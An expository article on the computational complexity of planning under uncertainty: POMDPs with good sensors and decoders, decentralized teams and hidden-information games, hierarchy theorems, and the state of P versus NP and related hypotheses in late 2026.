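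In the reduction behind the bound, a hidden clause can make planning hard even when the sensor often reveals it. As in the proof for blind MDPs, the planner sets all the variables in repeated trials while a random clause is hidden. At each step, the sensor displays the full state, including the clause, with probability γ and a random state otherwise. A planner that learns the clause can easily satisfy it, so the planner is certain to need a setting that satisfies the whole formula only in trials where every display is random.

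If the planner set one variable per step, trials with only random displays would be so rare that the problem would need exponentially many trials, and its table would be exponentially long. Golowich and colleagues shorten the trials by letting each action set a block of variables. With 98 variables and γ = 1/2, each action sets seven variables, so there are 128 actions and a trial takes 14 steps. About one trial in 16,000 then has only random displays. The full problem has about two trillion trials, so an unsatisfiable formula will almost certainly cause a failure.

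This makes K exponential in the square root of n, so K^(log K) is exponential in n. A planning algorithm that took much less than K^(log K) time would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

Under the same hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues proved that it is not enough for every pair of states to produce clearly different signals. This condition can fall short, for example, when each state has two signals and produces each with probability one half.

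| State | Possible signals |
|---|---|
| 1 | A or B |
| 2 | C or D |
| 3 | A or C |
| 4 | B or D |

No two states have the same pair of signals. But if the state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, all four signals are equally likely, and the same is true if it is equally likely to be 3 or 4. The next signal therefore can't help distinguish these two beliefs, so γ is 0.

### Planning with a decoder

Dobson and colleagues found that a weaker condition, decodability, also allows quasi-polynomial planning. A decoder is a rule, possibly randomized, that guesses the state from the latest signal alone. A POMDP is decodable with constant ρ if some decoder guesses correctly with probability at least ρ in every state.

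If the planner knew that the decoder's guess three steps ago was right, it could compute its present belief from that guess and the actions and signals since then, ignoring everything earlier. The planner never learns which guesses were right, but a long enough window almost certainly contains a correct one. With ρ = 0.25, a window of 17 steps contains at least one correct guess with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99.2%.

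The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin to mark some of the correct guesses as "reveals". A reveal occurs at each step with probability ρ/2, regardless of the state and what happened before. The window is long enough that, very likely, every stretch of that length in the task contains a reveal.

The planner keeps a summary with three parts:

- the number of the current step
- the actions, signals and guesses in the recent window
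- a probability, rounded to a grid, for each possible time of the last reveal.

Suppose the last reveal was two steps ago with probability 0.6 and five steps ago with probability 0.4. The planner computes one belief from the guess made two steps ago and another from the guess made five steps ago, and then averages them with weights 0.6 and 0.4. After the next action and signal, it can update the whole summary without consulting anything older than the window. Dynamic programming over all possible summaries then gives a policy within ε of the best total reward, in time at most a polynomial multiplied by

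(C₁AOSH/ε) to the power C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. For a fixed ρ, this is quasi-polynomial.

This method works even if the influence of older history doesn't fade, because that history can still affect the probabilities for the last reveal. Dobson and colleagues give an example where a wrong starting belief fades very slowly even though the sensors are good by a related measure. In that example, a planner that discarded old history would need a window of recent history that grows in proportion to the number of states.

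Observability implies decodability, with ρ at least γ²/9, but a problem can be decodable without being observable. In the Tiger problem, opening a door gives no information about the tiger's new position, so the problem is not observable. A random guess of its position is still right half the time, so ρ is at least 0.5. Observability also requires at least as many different signals as states, but a problem with fewer signals can still be decodable. If each signal can come from at most m states, a decoder that picks one of them at random is right with probability at least 1/m.

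The condition is also easier to check, because linear programming can find the best decoder and its ρ in polynomial time, while computing the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard. The main proof strategy came from ChatGPT, which produced it for a narrower class of sensors. Dobson and colleagues recognised that it worked for all decodable problems.

Every POMDP with S states is decodable with ρ = 1/S, since a decoder can ignore the signal and guess the state at random. This does not make every POMDP easy, because the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ. A blind MDP with 1,000 states has ρ = 0.001, which makes the exponent 250 times as large as with ρ = 0.25. The running time is quasi-polynomial only if ρ stays above a fixed positive value as the problem grows.

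Even with a good decoder, the guarantee does not give a practical algorithm. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 observations, each step in the window has 1,000 possible combinations of action, observation and guessed state, so a 17-step window allows 10⁵¹ histories. The proof requires a longer window because it counts only some correct guesses as reveals and the method must work throughout the task. The table uses the window length from the proof, for ρ = 0.25, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a permitted total loss of 1.

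| Horizon | Window in the proof | Possible windows | Possible complete histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 85 steps | 10²⁵⁵ | about 10¹⁹⁸ |
| 10,000 steps | 159 steps | 10⁴⁷⁷ | about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

For 100 steps, listing every complete history would be less work than listing the windows, which are more numerous because they also include the decoder's guesses. The method has an advantage only for much longer tasks, and even then there are far too many windows to list. Dobson and colleagues note that the 2022 algorithm has a better running time than theirs on observable problems with long horizons.

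Both methods need little memory while the planner acts. If the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps are all at most K, the planner has to retain a number of bits proportional to (log K)². It still has to do the long computation beforehand, or repeat parts of it while acting, because the table of actions for all possible summaries is very large. Golowich and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, some POMDPs without such sensors have no nearly best policy with a quasi-polynomial description.

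### When the sensor reveals the state half the time

Bovy and colleagues proved that finding the exact best policy remains PSPACE-hard even when the sensor reveals the true state with probability one half at every step and gives ordinary signals otherwise. The algorithm of Dobson and colleagues still finds a nearly best policy in quasi-polynomial time, because a decoder for this sensor is right at least half the time.

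The results are compatible because the exact problem can depend on extremely rare events. The hardness proof again requires an expected penalty of exactly 0, so the policy must avoid the penalty even in the rare runs where the sensor never reveals the state. In those runs it has to satisfy every clause, as it would if the sensor could not reveal the state at all.

A run of H steps without a reveal has probability 1/2ᴴ. If the formula is false, the argument therefore guarantees an expected penalty of only

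1/(m × 2ʳ × 2ᴴ)

for m clauses and r coin flips. With 100 clauses, 25 coin flips and 51 steps, this is about 10⁻²⁵. An exact planner has to distinguish it from 0, but a planner that accepts an error of 0.01 does not.

Repeating the problem would magnify the difference, as it did for blind MDPs, but a penalty this small could take about 10²⁵ rounds to become noticeable. A problem with that many rounds would be far too long to fit in a table of polynomial size.

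Bovy and colleagues also considered sensors that either reveal the state or show nothing. The planner then needs to know only which state it last saw, when it saw it, and the current time. With 100 states and 50 steps, a policy needs at most about 250,000 entries, plus one per step for when it has not yet seen a state. A program can check a proposed policy of this size in polynomial time, which puts exact planning in NP. The problem is NP-complete, even if the sensor reveals some states more often than others.

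The next table compares exact planning with planning to within a small constant error, for rewards between 0 and 1.

| What the sensor shows at each step | Exactly best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| the state half the time, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | quasi-polynomial time |
| the state half the time, otherwise ordinary signals | PSPACE-complete | quasi-polynomial time |
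| ordinary signals only | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |
| the state every time | polynomial time | polynomial time |

### Planners that are unsure of the model

All the algorithms above assume that the planner knows the probabilities of every transition and signal. Bovy and colleagues also study a planner that has a list of possible models but does not know which is right. This planner looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward across the listed models is as high as possible.

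Such a planner may have to act at random. Suppose the reward is behind the left-hand door in one model and the right-hand door in another, and the planner can open only one door. If it always opens the same door, it earns nothing in one of the models, whereas flipping a coin earns it half the reward on average in both.

Whether this uncertainty makes planning harder depends on what the planner is unsure of.

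| What may differ between the models | Difficulty with one known model | Difficulty with several possible models |
|---|---|---|
| anything, if the planner has no sensors | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| anything, if actions and signals are deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| which label the sensor gives to each state | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| how often each state reveals itself | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
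| one rate at which all states reveal themselves | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Without sensors, uncertainty about the model makes planning no harder, because the model can be treated as a hidden part of the state. If the planner knew the probability of each model, it would face a single larger blind MDP, and a fixed sequence of actions would be best. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that, for n possible models, the best worst-case policy chooses at random among at most n sequences. A program can check a proposed set of sequences in polynomial time.

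This argument fails when the planner has sensors, because an observation can mean different things in different models. The proof for uncertain reveal rates uses one model for each clause of a quantified formula. The planner sets variables, and after each one it tries to guess a hidden coin flip. In a given model, the sensor is likely to reveal the coin only if the latest value makes that model's clause true. To have a good chance of guessing correctly in every model, the planner has to make every clause true.

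Suppose the reveal rate is unknown but the same in every state, and the models differ in nothing else. The worst model is then the one with the lowest rate, because more frequent reveals cannot lower the best expected reward. The planner can find the best policy for that model and ignore the others.

A planner that remembers only the latest observation and the time cannot recall its earlier random choices, so it has to make each new one independently. With several models, finding the best policy for such a planner is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is NP-hard and can be solved in polynomial space.

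More memory can make this problem easier. For n models without sensors, a planner with n memory states can choose one of the n sequences at random at the start and remember its choice. Finding the best policy is then NP-complete. If the planner is guaranteed only 0.9n memory states, or any other fixed fraction of n below 1, the problem is again as hard as solving polynomial systems.

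## What do opponents and separated teammates add?

A POMDP treats everything outside the planner's control as chance, but in war an enemy chooses where to hide, and friendly units cannot always share what they see. An enemy adds little to the worst-case difficulty of finding a plan that is certain to succeed, while teammates who cannot talk to each other add far more.

### An enemy who hides

Suppose a submarine is in one of four pens in a row. A searcher checks one pen each day, and each night the submarine has to move to a neighbouring pen. The searcher is certain to find it within four days by checking pens 2, 3, 3 and 2, in that order.

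| Day | Pen to check | Possible pens before the check | Possible pens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | none |

This is a conformant plan. It covers every route the submarine could take, so it works whether the submarine moves at random or its captain has read the plan.

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, proved that deciding who wins is complete for doubly exponential time when each player can hide part of the position from the other. In blindfold games, where one player sees none of the other's moves, the problem is complete for exponential memory. Contingent and conformant planning, respectively, are complete for the same two classes. This makes sense because a plan that must always succeed has to work even if an opponent chooses the outcome of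 every action.

The difficulty comes from positions that look the same to the player whose turn it is. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, require a strategy to depend only on what the player has seen. The player therefore needs a single move that wins in every position that fits its observations. Their algorithm treats each set of possible positions as a single visible position, as the method for contingent planning does.

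Reif and Peterson also show that replacing all the opponents with a single one who sees everything does not change whether a team can force a win. Hiding information from the opponents therefore doesn't help a plan that must succeed with certainty. It does help a planner that accepts some risk and acts at random. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, but a coin flip wins half the time as long as the opponent can't see the result before choosing.

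### Games small enough to write out

Koller and Megiddo (1992) found a method for solving two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players remember everything they have seen and done, the method finds the best randomized strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible sequence of moves and chance events.

Methods of this kind use linear programming, which can be fast because it can avoid listing every complete plan. In a simple card game where a player may hold any of 20 cards and can bet or pass with each, the player has 2²⁰ (about a million) complete plans but only 40 combinations of a card and an action. Against any fixed opponent, the average payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities of these 40 combinations, so a program can choose those probabilities directly.

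Randomizing makes the problem easier here. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) report that the problem is NP-complete if the game includes chance and hidden information and the player must commit to a plan without randomness. By contrast, randomizing made the problem harder for the planner without memory that Vlassis and colleagues studied.

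The method's weakness is the size of the tree. A game with ten options at each of 40 moves has 10⁴⁰ possible endings, although its rules may fit on a page. The method can therefore take time exponential in the length of the rules. According to *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, computing the exact value is EXP-hard even for games in which each side chooses once and a small circuit computes the payoff. Approximating the value to within a fixed error is much easier, since a randomized polynomial-time program can do it with a subroutine for problems in NP. Carminati's doctoral thesis on team games notes that programs with superhuman results at poker also compute approximate strategies.

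### Two units with separate reports

A decentralized POMDP has several agents that share one reward but see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it for two agents. The transition probabilities T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) and the reward depend on both agents' actions. After each step, agent 1 receives observation o₁ and agent 2 receives o₂. Each agent's policy gives an action for every history of its own observations. With only one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

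For example, suppose an enemy guards one of two mountain passes, north or south, with equal probability. Two units each receive one report of which pass is open. Each report is right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each unit then attacks through the north, attacks through the south or holds its position. The units earn 10 points if both attack through the open pass and 0 if both hold. Any other outcome loses 30 points, including an attack by one unit alone.

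If each unit follows its own report, both attack through the open pass with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The average result is

0.7225 × 10 − 0.2775 × 30 = −1.1.

None of the 81 possible pairs of policies averages more than 0, so the best plan is for both units to hold regardless of what they hear.

Now give the units a free and instant radio link. They can attack when the reports agree and hold when they differ. Both reports are right with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225, so the average becomes

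0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 30 = 6.55.

The link turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP. A single planner receives a pair of reports as one observation and chooses a pair of orders as one action. It updates its belief from both reports, as in the Tiger problem.

With the link, there are more policies, but the best one is easier to find. Each of the four pairs of reports can lead to any of nine pairs of orders, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 policies. But the planner can treat each pair of reports separately, so it needs to evaluate only 4 × 9 = 36 combinations. Without the link, the right order for unit 1 after it hears "north" depends on what unit 2 would do after hearing "north" and after hearing "south", so the planner has to choose all these orders together.

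For the same reason, a belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action. Suppose both units receive the same report, and both know this. If the report is "north", each believes with probability 0.85 that the northern pass is open, and attacking together earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 points on average. With separate reports, a unit that hears "north" has the same belief about the pass, but the best plan is to hold, because the chance that its partner also heard "north" is only 0.745.

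In a longer task, each unit would need to know how likely its partner is to have seen each of exponentially many histories, and how the partner would respond to each. The partner's best policy depends in turn on what the first unit would do after each of its own possible histories.

### Why two agents are enough for NEXP

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a decentralized POMDP is NEXP-complete with two or more agents, when the deadline is shorter than the number of states. With one agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The decentralized problem is in NEXP because a program can check a proposed pair of policies in exponential time by listing every history and computing the average reward. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time program can solve the decentralized problem. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes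 that solving it may take doubly exponential time in practice.

The hardness proof starts from a tiling problem. The input gives the side length of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules for which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. One corner must hold a particular tile. The question is whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule. The side length is written in binary, so 11 digits can specify a 1,024 by 1,024 board, which has over a million cells.

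In the planning problem, a random process gives each agent the address of one cell, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The agents incur a penalty in three cases:

- they have the same cell but name different tiles
- they have neighbouring cells and their tiles break a rule
- they both have the special corner and name the wrong tile.

Neither agent knows its partner's cell, which could be the same as its own or next to it. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, the two agents must answer from a single valid tiling of the whole board, agreed in advance. Their policies therefore have to contain a solution to the tiling problem.

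The table of states must stay small, but giving each pair of cells on this board its own state would require about 10¹² of them. In Bernstein and colleagues' construction, the process instead sends each address one binary digit at a time and discards each digit immediately, except for one randomly chosen digit per agent. After the agents name their tiles, they repeat their addresses digit by digit. A small automaton compares the two addresses as they arrive and determines whether the cells are identical, neighbouring or neither.

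An agent cannot be sure of avoiding a penalty by repeating a false address, because it does not know which digit the process remembers, and any false digit could be that one. The remembered digit serves the same purpose as the hidden clause and the watched cell in the earlier proofs. For a board with side n, the whole exchange takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is 44 steps for a side of 1,024.

Each agent sees which digit of its partner's address the process remembers, so together the agents see the full state at every step. If they could talk, each could tell the other which digit to repeat correctly. They could then change the other digits so that their cells seemed far apart, and no tiling rule would apply.

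When teammates' combined observations reveal the full state and they can share their observations freely, the planning problem is an MDP that dynamic programming solves in polynomial time. The same problem is NEXP-complete if they cannot communicate. So the guarantees for planners with good sensors do not apply to a team whose members each see only part of the state and cannot share what they see.

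The same jump occurs in logical formulas. In an ordinary quantified formula, each "there exists" variable may depend on every variable before it. A dependency quantified formula specifies which earlier variables each "there exists" variable may depend on. Suppose two players each answer yes or no after two coin flips, and their answers must differ exactly when both coins land heads. A single player who sees both coins can always give a correct pair of answers. If one player sees only the first coin and the other sees only the second, they must fail in at least one of the four cases. Each player has one answer for heads and one for tails, and each of these is used in two cases. The number of cases in which the players' answers differ is therefore even, but the rule requires exactly one.

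Deciding whether a dependency quantified formula is true is NEXP-complete, whereas for ordinary quantified formulas it is PSPACE-complete. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, point out that a single round is enough for NEXP-completeness, with the opponent setting its variables and then each teammate setting its own.

### Separated teammates against an opponent

The undecidability results for a single planner involve chance and plans that may fail. When separated teammates face an opponent, no program can always decide whether the team can guarantee a win, even without chance events. Peterson and Reif published this claim in 1979. In *Constraint Logic* (2008), Demaine and Hearn found that one of the games in that paper is decidable, and that the argument required players not to know how many turns their teammates had taken. They proved the result for games with a fixed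 turn order, and two teammates, one opponent and a finite board are enough.

In one team game, each teammate must recite two copies, A and B, of the complete run of a computer program, symbol by symbol, until the program halts. On every turn, the opponent privately tells each teammate which copy to continue.

The opponent can bring the two teammates' copies to the same point and check that they match. It can also let one copy get one step of the computation ahead, then check that this step follows the program's rules. Both checks compare only a few symbols at a time, so they fit on a finite board. A teammate never knows how far its partner's copies have got, and any symbol it recites might be part of a check, so the team can force a win only by reciting a true run that halts. A method for deciding whether the team can force a win would therefore solve the halting problem.

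A finite board can encode a computation of unlimited length, even though some position must eventually repeat. Demaine and Hearn explain that the players cannot tell when a position repeats, so they may need to remember the entire game. For a single player with hidden information, a program can replace this history with the set of possible positions, but for a team it also matters what each member has seen, and no finite set of positions records that in general.

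*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) uses a similar game to prove that it is undecidable whether a team can force a win in Team Fortress 2, Super Smash Brothers: Brawl and Mario Kart. In the construction, one player's location on the map represents the state of a small machine, and teammates open paths to control where that player can go next. The proof relies on specially designed maps and play of unlimited length. If the number of moves has a polynomial limit, team games are NEXP-complete, according to Demaine and Hearn.

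Reif and Peterson proved that the problem is decidable, even without a limit on the number of moves, if the teammates can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Players who see exactly the same things count as one. Each further group with its own partial view can add another exponential to the running time, which is doubly exponential with one such group and triply exponential with two. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (Peterson, Reif and Azhar, 2001) proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

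Two units cannot be ranked in this way if neither sees what the other sees, even if a headquarters receives every report from both. Reif and Peterson state that for any such arrangement of who sees what, there is a game for which no program can decide whether the team can force a win.

### Commanders with and without links

A commander with reliable links to all units can plan as one agent with many sensors. If the operation has a deadline and we set aside the enemy's choices, the problem is an ordinary POMDP. The results for nearly optimal plans then apply, with the units' combined reports as the observations. Planning for a large force is still difficult because the number of joint orders grows exponentially with the number of units. Ten units with three options each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible joint orders at every step.

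The links must carry all relevant information before each decision. Bernstein and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that remains efficient when all information arrives one step late. If the agents share information only every K steps, another algorithm must consider a number of states that grows doubly exponentially with K. If that number were 2 to the power 2ᴷ, it would rise from 256 for K = 3 to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for K = 6.

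Letting teammates send messages does not always make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied several classes of team problems ranging in difficulty from P to NEXP. Adding direct or indirect communication between the agents left the worst-case complexity of each class unchanged, though communication can still improve the team's results. The problem becomes a single POMDP only if teammates share all their information at no cost. A team with a limited channel also has to plan what to send and when.

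If the enemy jams every link, the commander has to give each unit its instructions in advance, and finding the best set of instructions is NEXP-complete. Giving every unit a fixed sequence of actions makes the calculation easier, but the units can then no longer respond to what they see. The whole force becomes a blind MDP, for which planning to a deadline is NP-complete.

The loss from jamming can be large. A separated team is equivalent to a single player who keeps forgetting what it has seen. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that the benefit of restoring such a player's memory has no general limit. In the example of the two passes, even a one-way link recovers more than half of the lost points.

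| Link between the units | Best plan | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| none | both hold | 0 |
| unit 1 can send its report to unit 2 | both follow unit 1's report | 4 |
| both can send their reports | attack if the reports agree, otherwise hold | 6.55 |

With the one-way link, unit 2 knows when the reports differ but cannot tell unit 1 to hold. It still has to join the attack, because the team would certainly lose 30 points if unit 1 attacked alone.

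## Which bounds are proved, and which rest on unproved assumptions?

A completeness theorem only compares problems, so a planning problem that is complete for a class takes a long time only if some problem in the class does. Mathematicians have proved that the larger classes contain problems that take a long time, but they have not proved this for PSPACE or NP. For planning with good sensors, the known lower bound relied on a hypothesis that turned out to be false.

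| Planning problem | Difficulty | Is a polynomial-time program impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state, chance effects, no deadline | undecidable | yes, and so is any other program |
| contingent planning | 2-EXP-complete | yes |
| conformant planning | EXPSPACE-complete | yes |
| separated teammates with a deadline | NEXP-complete | yes |
| uncertain effects, everything visible, compact encoding | EXP-complete | yes |
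| POMDP with a deadline | PSPACE-complete | yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| classical planning, compact encoding | PSPACE-complete | yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| blind MDP with a deadline | NP-complete | yes, if P ≠ NP |
| nearly best plans with good sensors | at most quasi-polynomial time | yes, if SAT is hard enough |

### Turing's argument with a clock

The unconditional results for decidable problems come from the hierarchy theorems, which show that programs can solve more problems with enough extra time or memory. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first of these theorems in 1965 by adding a time limit to Turing's argument about the halting problem.

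Let D be a program that reads the text of another program M, n symbols long, and runs M on that text for at most 2ⁿ steps. If M answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no"; otherwise D answers "yes". Unlike the program in Turing's proof, D always stops, and it runs in exponential time.

Suppose that a program Q gives the same answers as D in n³ steps. When D reads Q's text, it has time to run Q to the end, because 2ⁿ is larger than n³ for all n ≥ 10. D then gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two programs agree. The same argument works for any other polynomial, because we can add unused lines to Q until its text is long enough for 2ⁿ to exceed its running time. No polynomial-time program gives the same answers as D, so P and EXP differ.

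The same argument with a doubly exponential time limit separates EXP from 2-EXP, and with a limit on memory it separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE. Conformant planning is therefore provably harder than classical planning, which needs only polynomial memory. If polynomial memory were enough for conformant planning, it would be enough for every problem in EXPSPACE, which the theorem rules out. Contingent planning is also provably harder than classical planning, because exponential time is enough for classical planning but not for every problem in 2-EXP.

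The hierarchy theorems don't compare time bounds with memory bounds, so they don't separate neighbouring classes in the chain PSPACE, EXP, EXPSPACE, 2-EXP. They leave open whether contingent planning is harder than conformant planning, and whether planning for separated teammates is harder than planning for a single agent in a POMDP. Of the last two problems, only the team problem has been proved to lie outside P.

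An unconditional bound can still be weak at practical sizes, because a reduction usually makes the problem longer. Suppose a computation on an input of length n needs 2ⁿ steps, and a reduction turns it into a planning problem of length n³. The bound then guarantees only that some planning problems of length N need about 2 to the power N^(1/3) steps. That is about 10³⁰ steps when N is a million, but only 1,024 when N is 1,000.

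### The gap between P and PSPACE

POMDPs with a deadline can be solved in polynomial time if and only if P = PSPACE. The hierarchy theorems don't settle whether these classes are equal, because P limits time and PSPACE limits memory. They do prove that P and EXP differ. Since PSPACE contains P and is contained in EXP, it must differ from at least one of them. If P = PSPACE, then PSPACE and EXP differ, and planning with uncertain effects but full observability is harder than classical planning.

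P = PSPACE would also imply EXPSPACE = EXP, which would make contingent planning provably harder than conformant planning. One can add filler to the input of an EXPSPACE problem until the input is exponentially long. The problem then needs only polynomial memory relative to the new length, so by assumption it needs only polynomial time, which is exponential in the original length.

Since NP lies inside PSPACE, a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, and so that POMDP planning is intractable. If P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms could find the best action sequence for a blind MDP or the best memoryless policy. They could also decide whether a short conformant plan exists, by removing the three blocks of quantifiers in that problem one at a time. Each removal could raise the running time to a higher polynomial, but after three removals it would still be polynomial. The formulas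 in the POMDP proof have no fixed number of blocks, so POMDP planning could remain hard even if P = NP.

The clock argument cannot separate P from PSPACE by itself. It would still work if every program could answer any question about quantified Boolean formulas in one step, because D and Q would both have this ability. But P and PSPACE would then be equal, because polynomial time would be enough for everything that polynomial memory can do. A proof that they differ must therefore use some fact about computation that stops being true when programs have this ability. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published this kind of objection for P and NP in 1975.

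Another way to prove that no fast program solves a problem is to prove that no small circuit does. This works because circuits with about T log T gates can simulate any Turing machine that runs for T steps, a theorem cited in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). The paper calls such bounds for general computation "far beyond current techniques".

### P versus NP in December 2026

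P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a computer-checked proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are analogues of P and NP for circuits that only add and multiply numbers. The proofs concern the permanent of an n by n matrix, a relative of the determinant without the minus signs. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof requires a circuit of size at least

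e to the power c (log n)^(4/3)

for some constant c. This is more than any polynomial, though far below the roughly 2ⁿ gates of the best known circuits. From a first reading, Aaronson describes the proofs as a kind of compression followed by a diagonal argument, the method behind the hierarchy theorems.

Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after a proof of VP ≠ VNP. In a blog post the next day, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He was responding to a new lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices. He had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than resolving P versus NP.

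Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he argues that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every arrangement, and that mathematicians did so with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it.

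Fortnow's past predictions give some reason to doubt his timing. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the proofs in one of his papers, and admits he failed to imagine that within five years it would find proofs itself. For planning, however, what the answer is matters more than when it arrives, and he and Aaronson expect the same answer.

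Settling whether P equals NP could have little practical effect. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from it while existing programs solve the problems people care about. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps when n = 10.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm that refuted it. For n variables and m clauses, it is a polynomial in n + m multiplied by

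2 to the power C n log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

The exponent falls very slowly as a fraction of n. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it equals n at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every setting. It doesn't drop to half of n until there are 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving SAT in practice.

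Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (units of text). Like OpenAI's algorithm, Anthropic's also counts the settings that make the formula true.

Fortnow points out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, even though their proofs no longer hold. The new algorithms don't speed up every problem in NP. The best known method for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating that problem into 3SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3SAT with n variables in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed root of n.

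The reduction behind the K^(log K) lower bound for planning with good sensors still works, and its size shows how far 3SAT algorithms would have to improve before they left room for a polynomial-time planner. Golowich and colleagues turn a formula with n variables into a planning problem of size

K = C n⁷ e^(2√(γn)),

where C is another constant and γ measures the quality of the sensor. A planner that takes K^d steps, for some fixed d, would therefore decide the formula in about

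C^d n^(7d) e^(2d√(γn))

steps. For a fixed γ, this is 2 to a power proportional to √n. The new algorithms are nowhere near that fast. The comparison below is for a million variables, γ = 1/2 and all unknown constants set to 1.

| Method for deciding the formula | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| trying every setting | 10^301,000 |
| the new 3SAT algorithm | 10^291,000 |
| translating it for a planner that takes K² steps | 10^1,300 |

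A polynomial-time planner for these problems would be a far bigger advance on 3SAT than refuting the hypothesis requires. A faster 3SAT algorithm would not necessarily give a fast planner, because the reduction translates formulas into planning problems and not the reverse. A 3SAT algorithm that took 2^√n steps would only remove this obstacle to fast planning.

An older and weaker assumption can replace the one that failed. Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it, no deterministic algorithm solves SAT on inputs of L bits in time proportional to

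2 to the power L^(1−ε)

for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. The same paper observes that the new SAT algorithms do not save a fixed power, which is what a refutation would need. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) describes this hypothesis as still plausible.

The reduction by Golowich and colleagues also works for clauses of any length, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis can directly replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Since log K grows like √n, a planner that took K to the power (log K)^(1−δ) steps, for some fixed δ above 0, would solve SAT in time 2 to a power of about n^(1−δ/2). That would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which therefore rules out planning in K to the power (log K)^0.99 steps, for example. The planning bound is almost as strong as before. But experts relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years before it was refuted, so the fact that the older Satisfiability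 Hypothesis hasn't been refuted is only moderate evidence for it.

Golowich and colleagues had also used the failed hypothesis to show that planning can take exponential time when the only guarantee is that each pair of states produces clearly different signals. Their reduction turns a formula with m clauses into a planning problem of polynomial size. A planner with an error below 1/m would determine whether the formula is satisfiable, so planning this accurately is still intractable if P ≠ NP. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it again takes time exponential in some fixed power of the problem's size.

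### Quantum computers and other machines

These theorems describe ordinary computers, and another kind of machine might do better. Quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel", as Aaronson writes in his blog's banner. A quantum computer can hold a combination of exponentially many possibilities, but a measurement returns only one of them. The algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other, which is possible only for problems with suitable structure.

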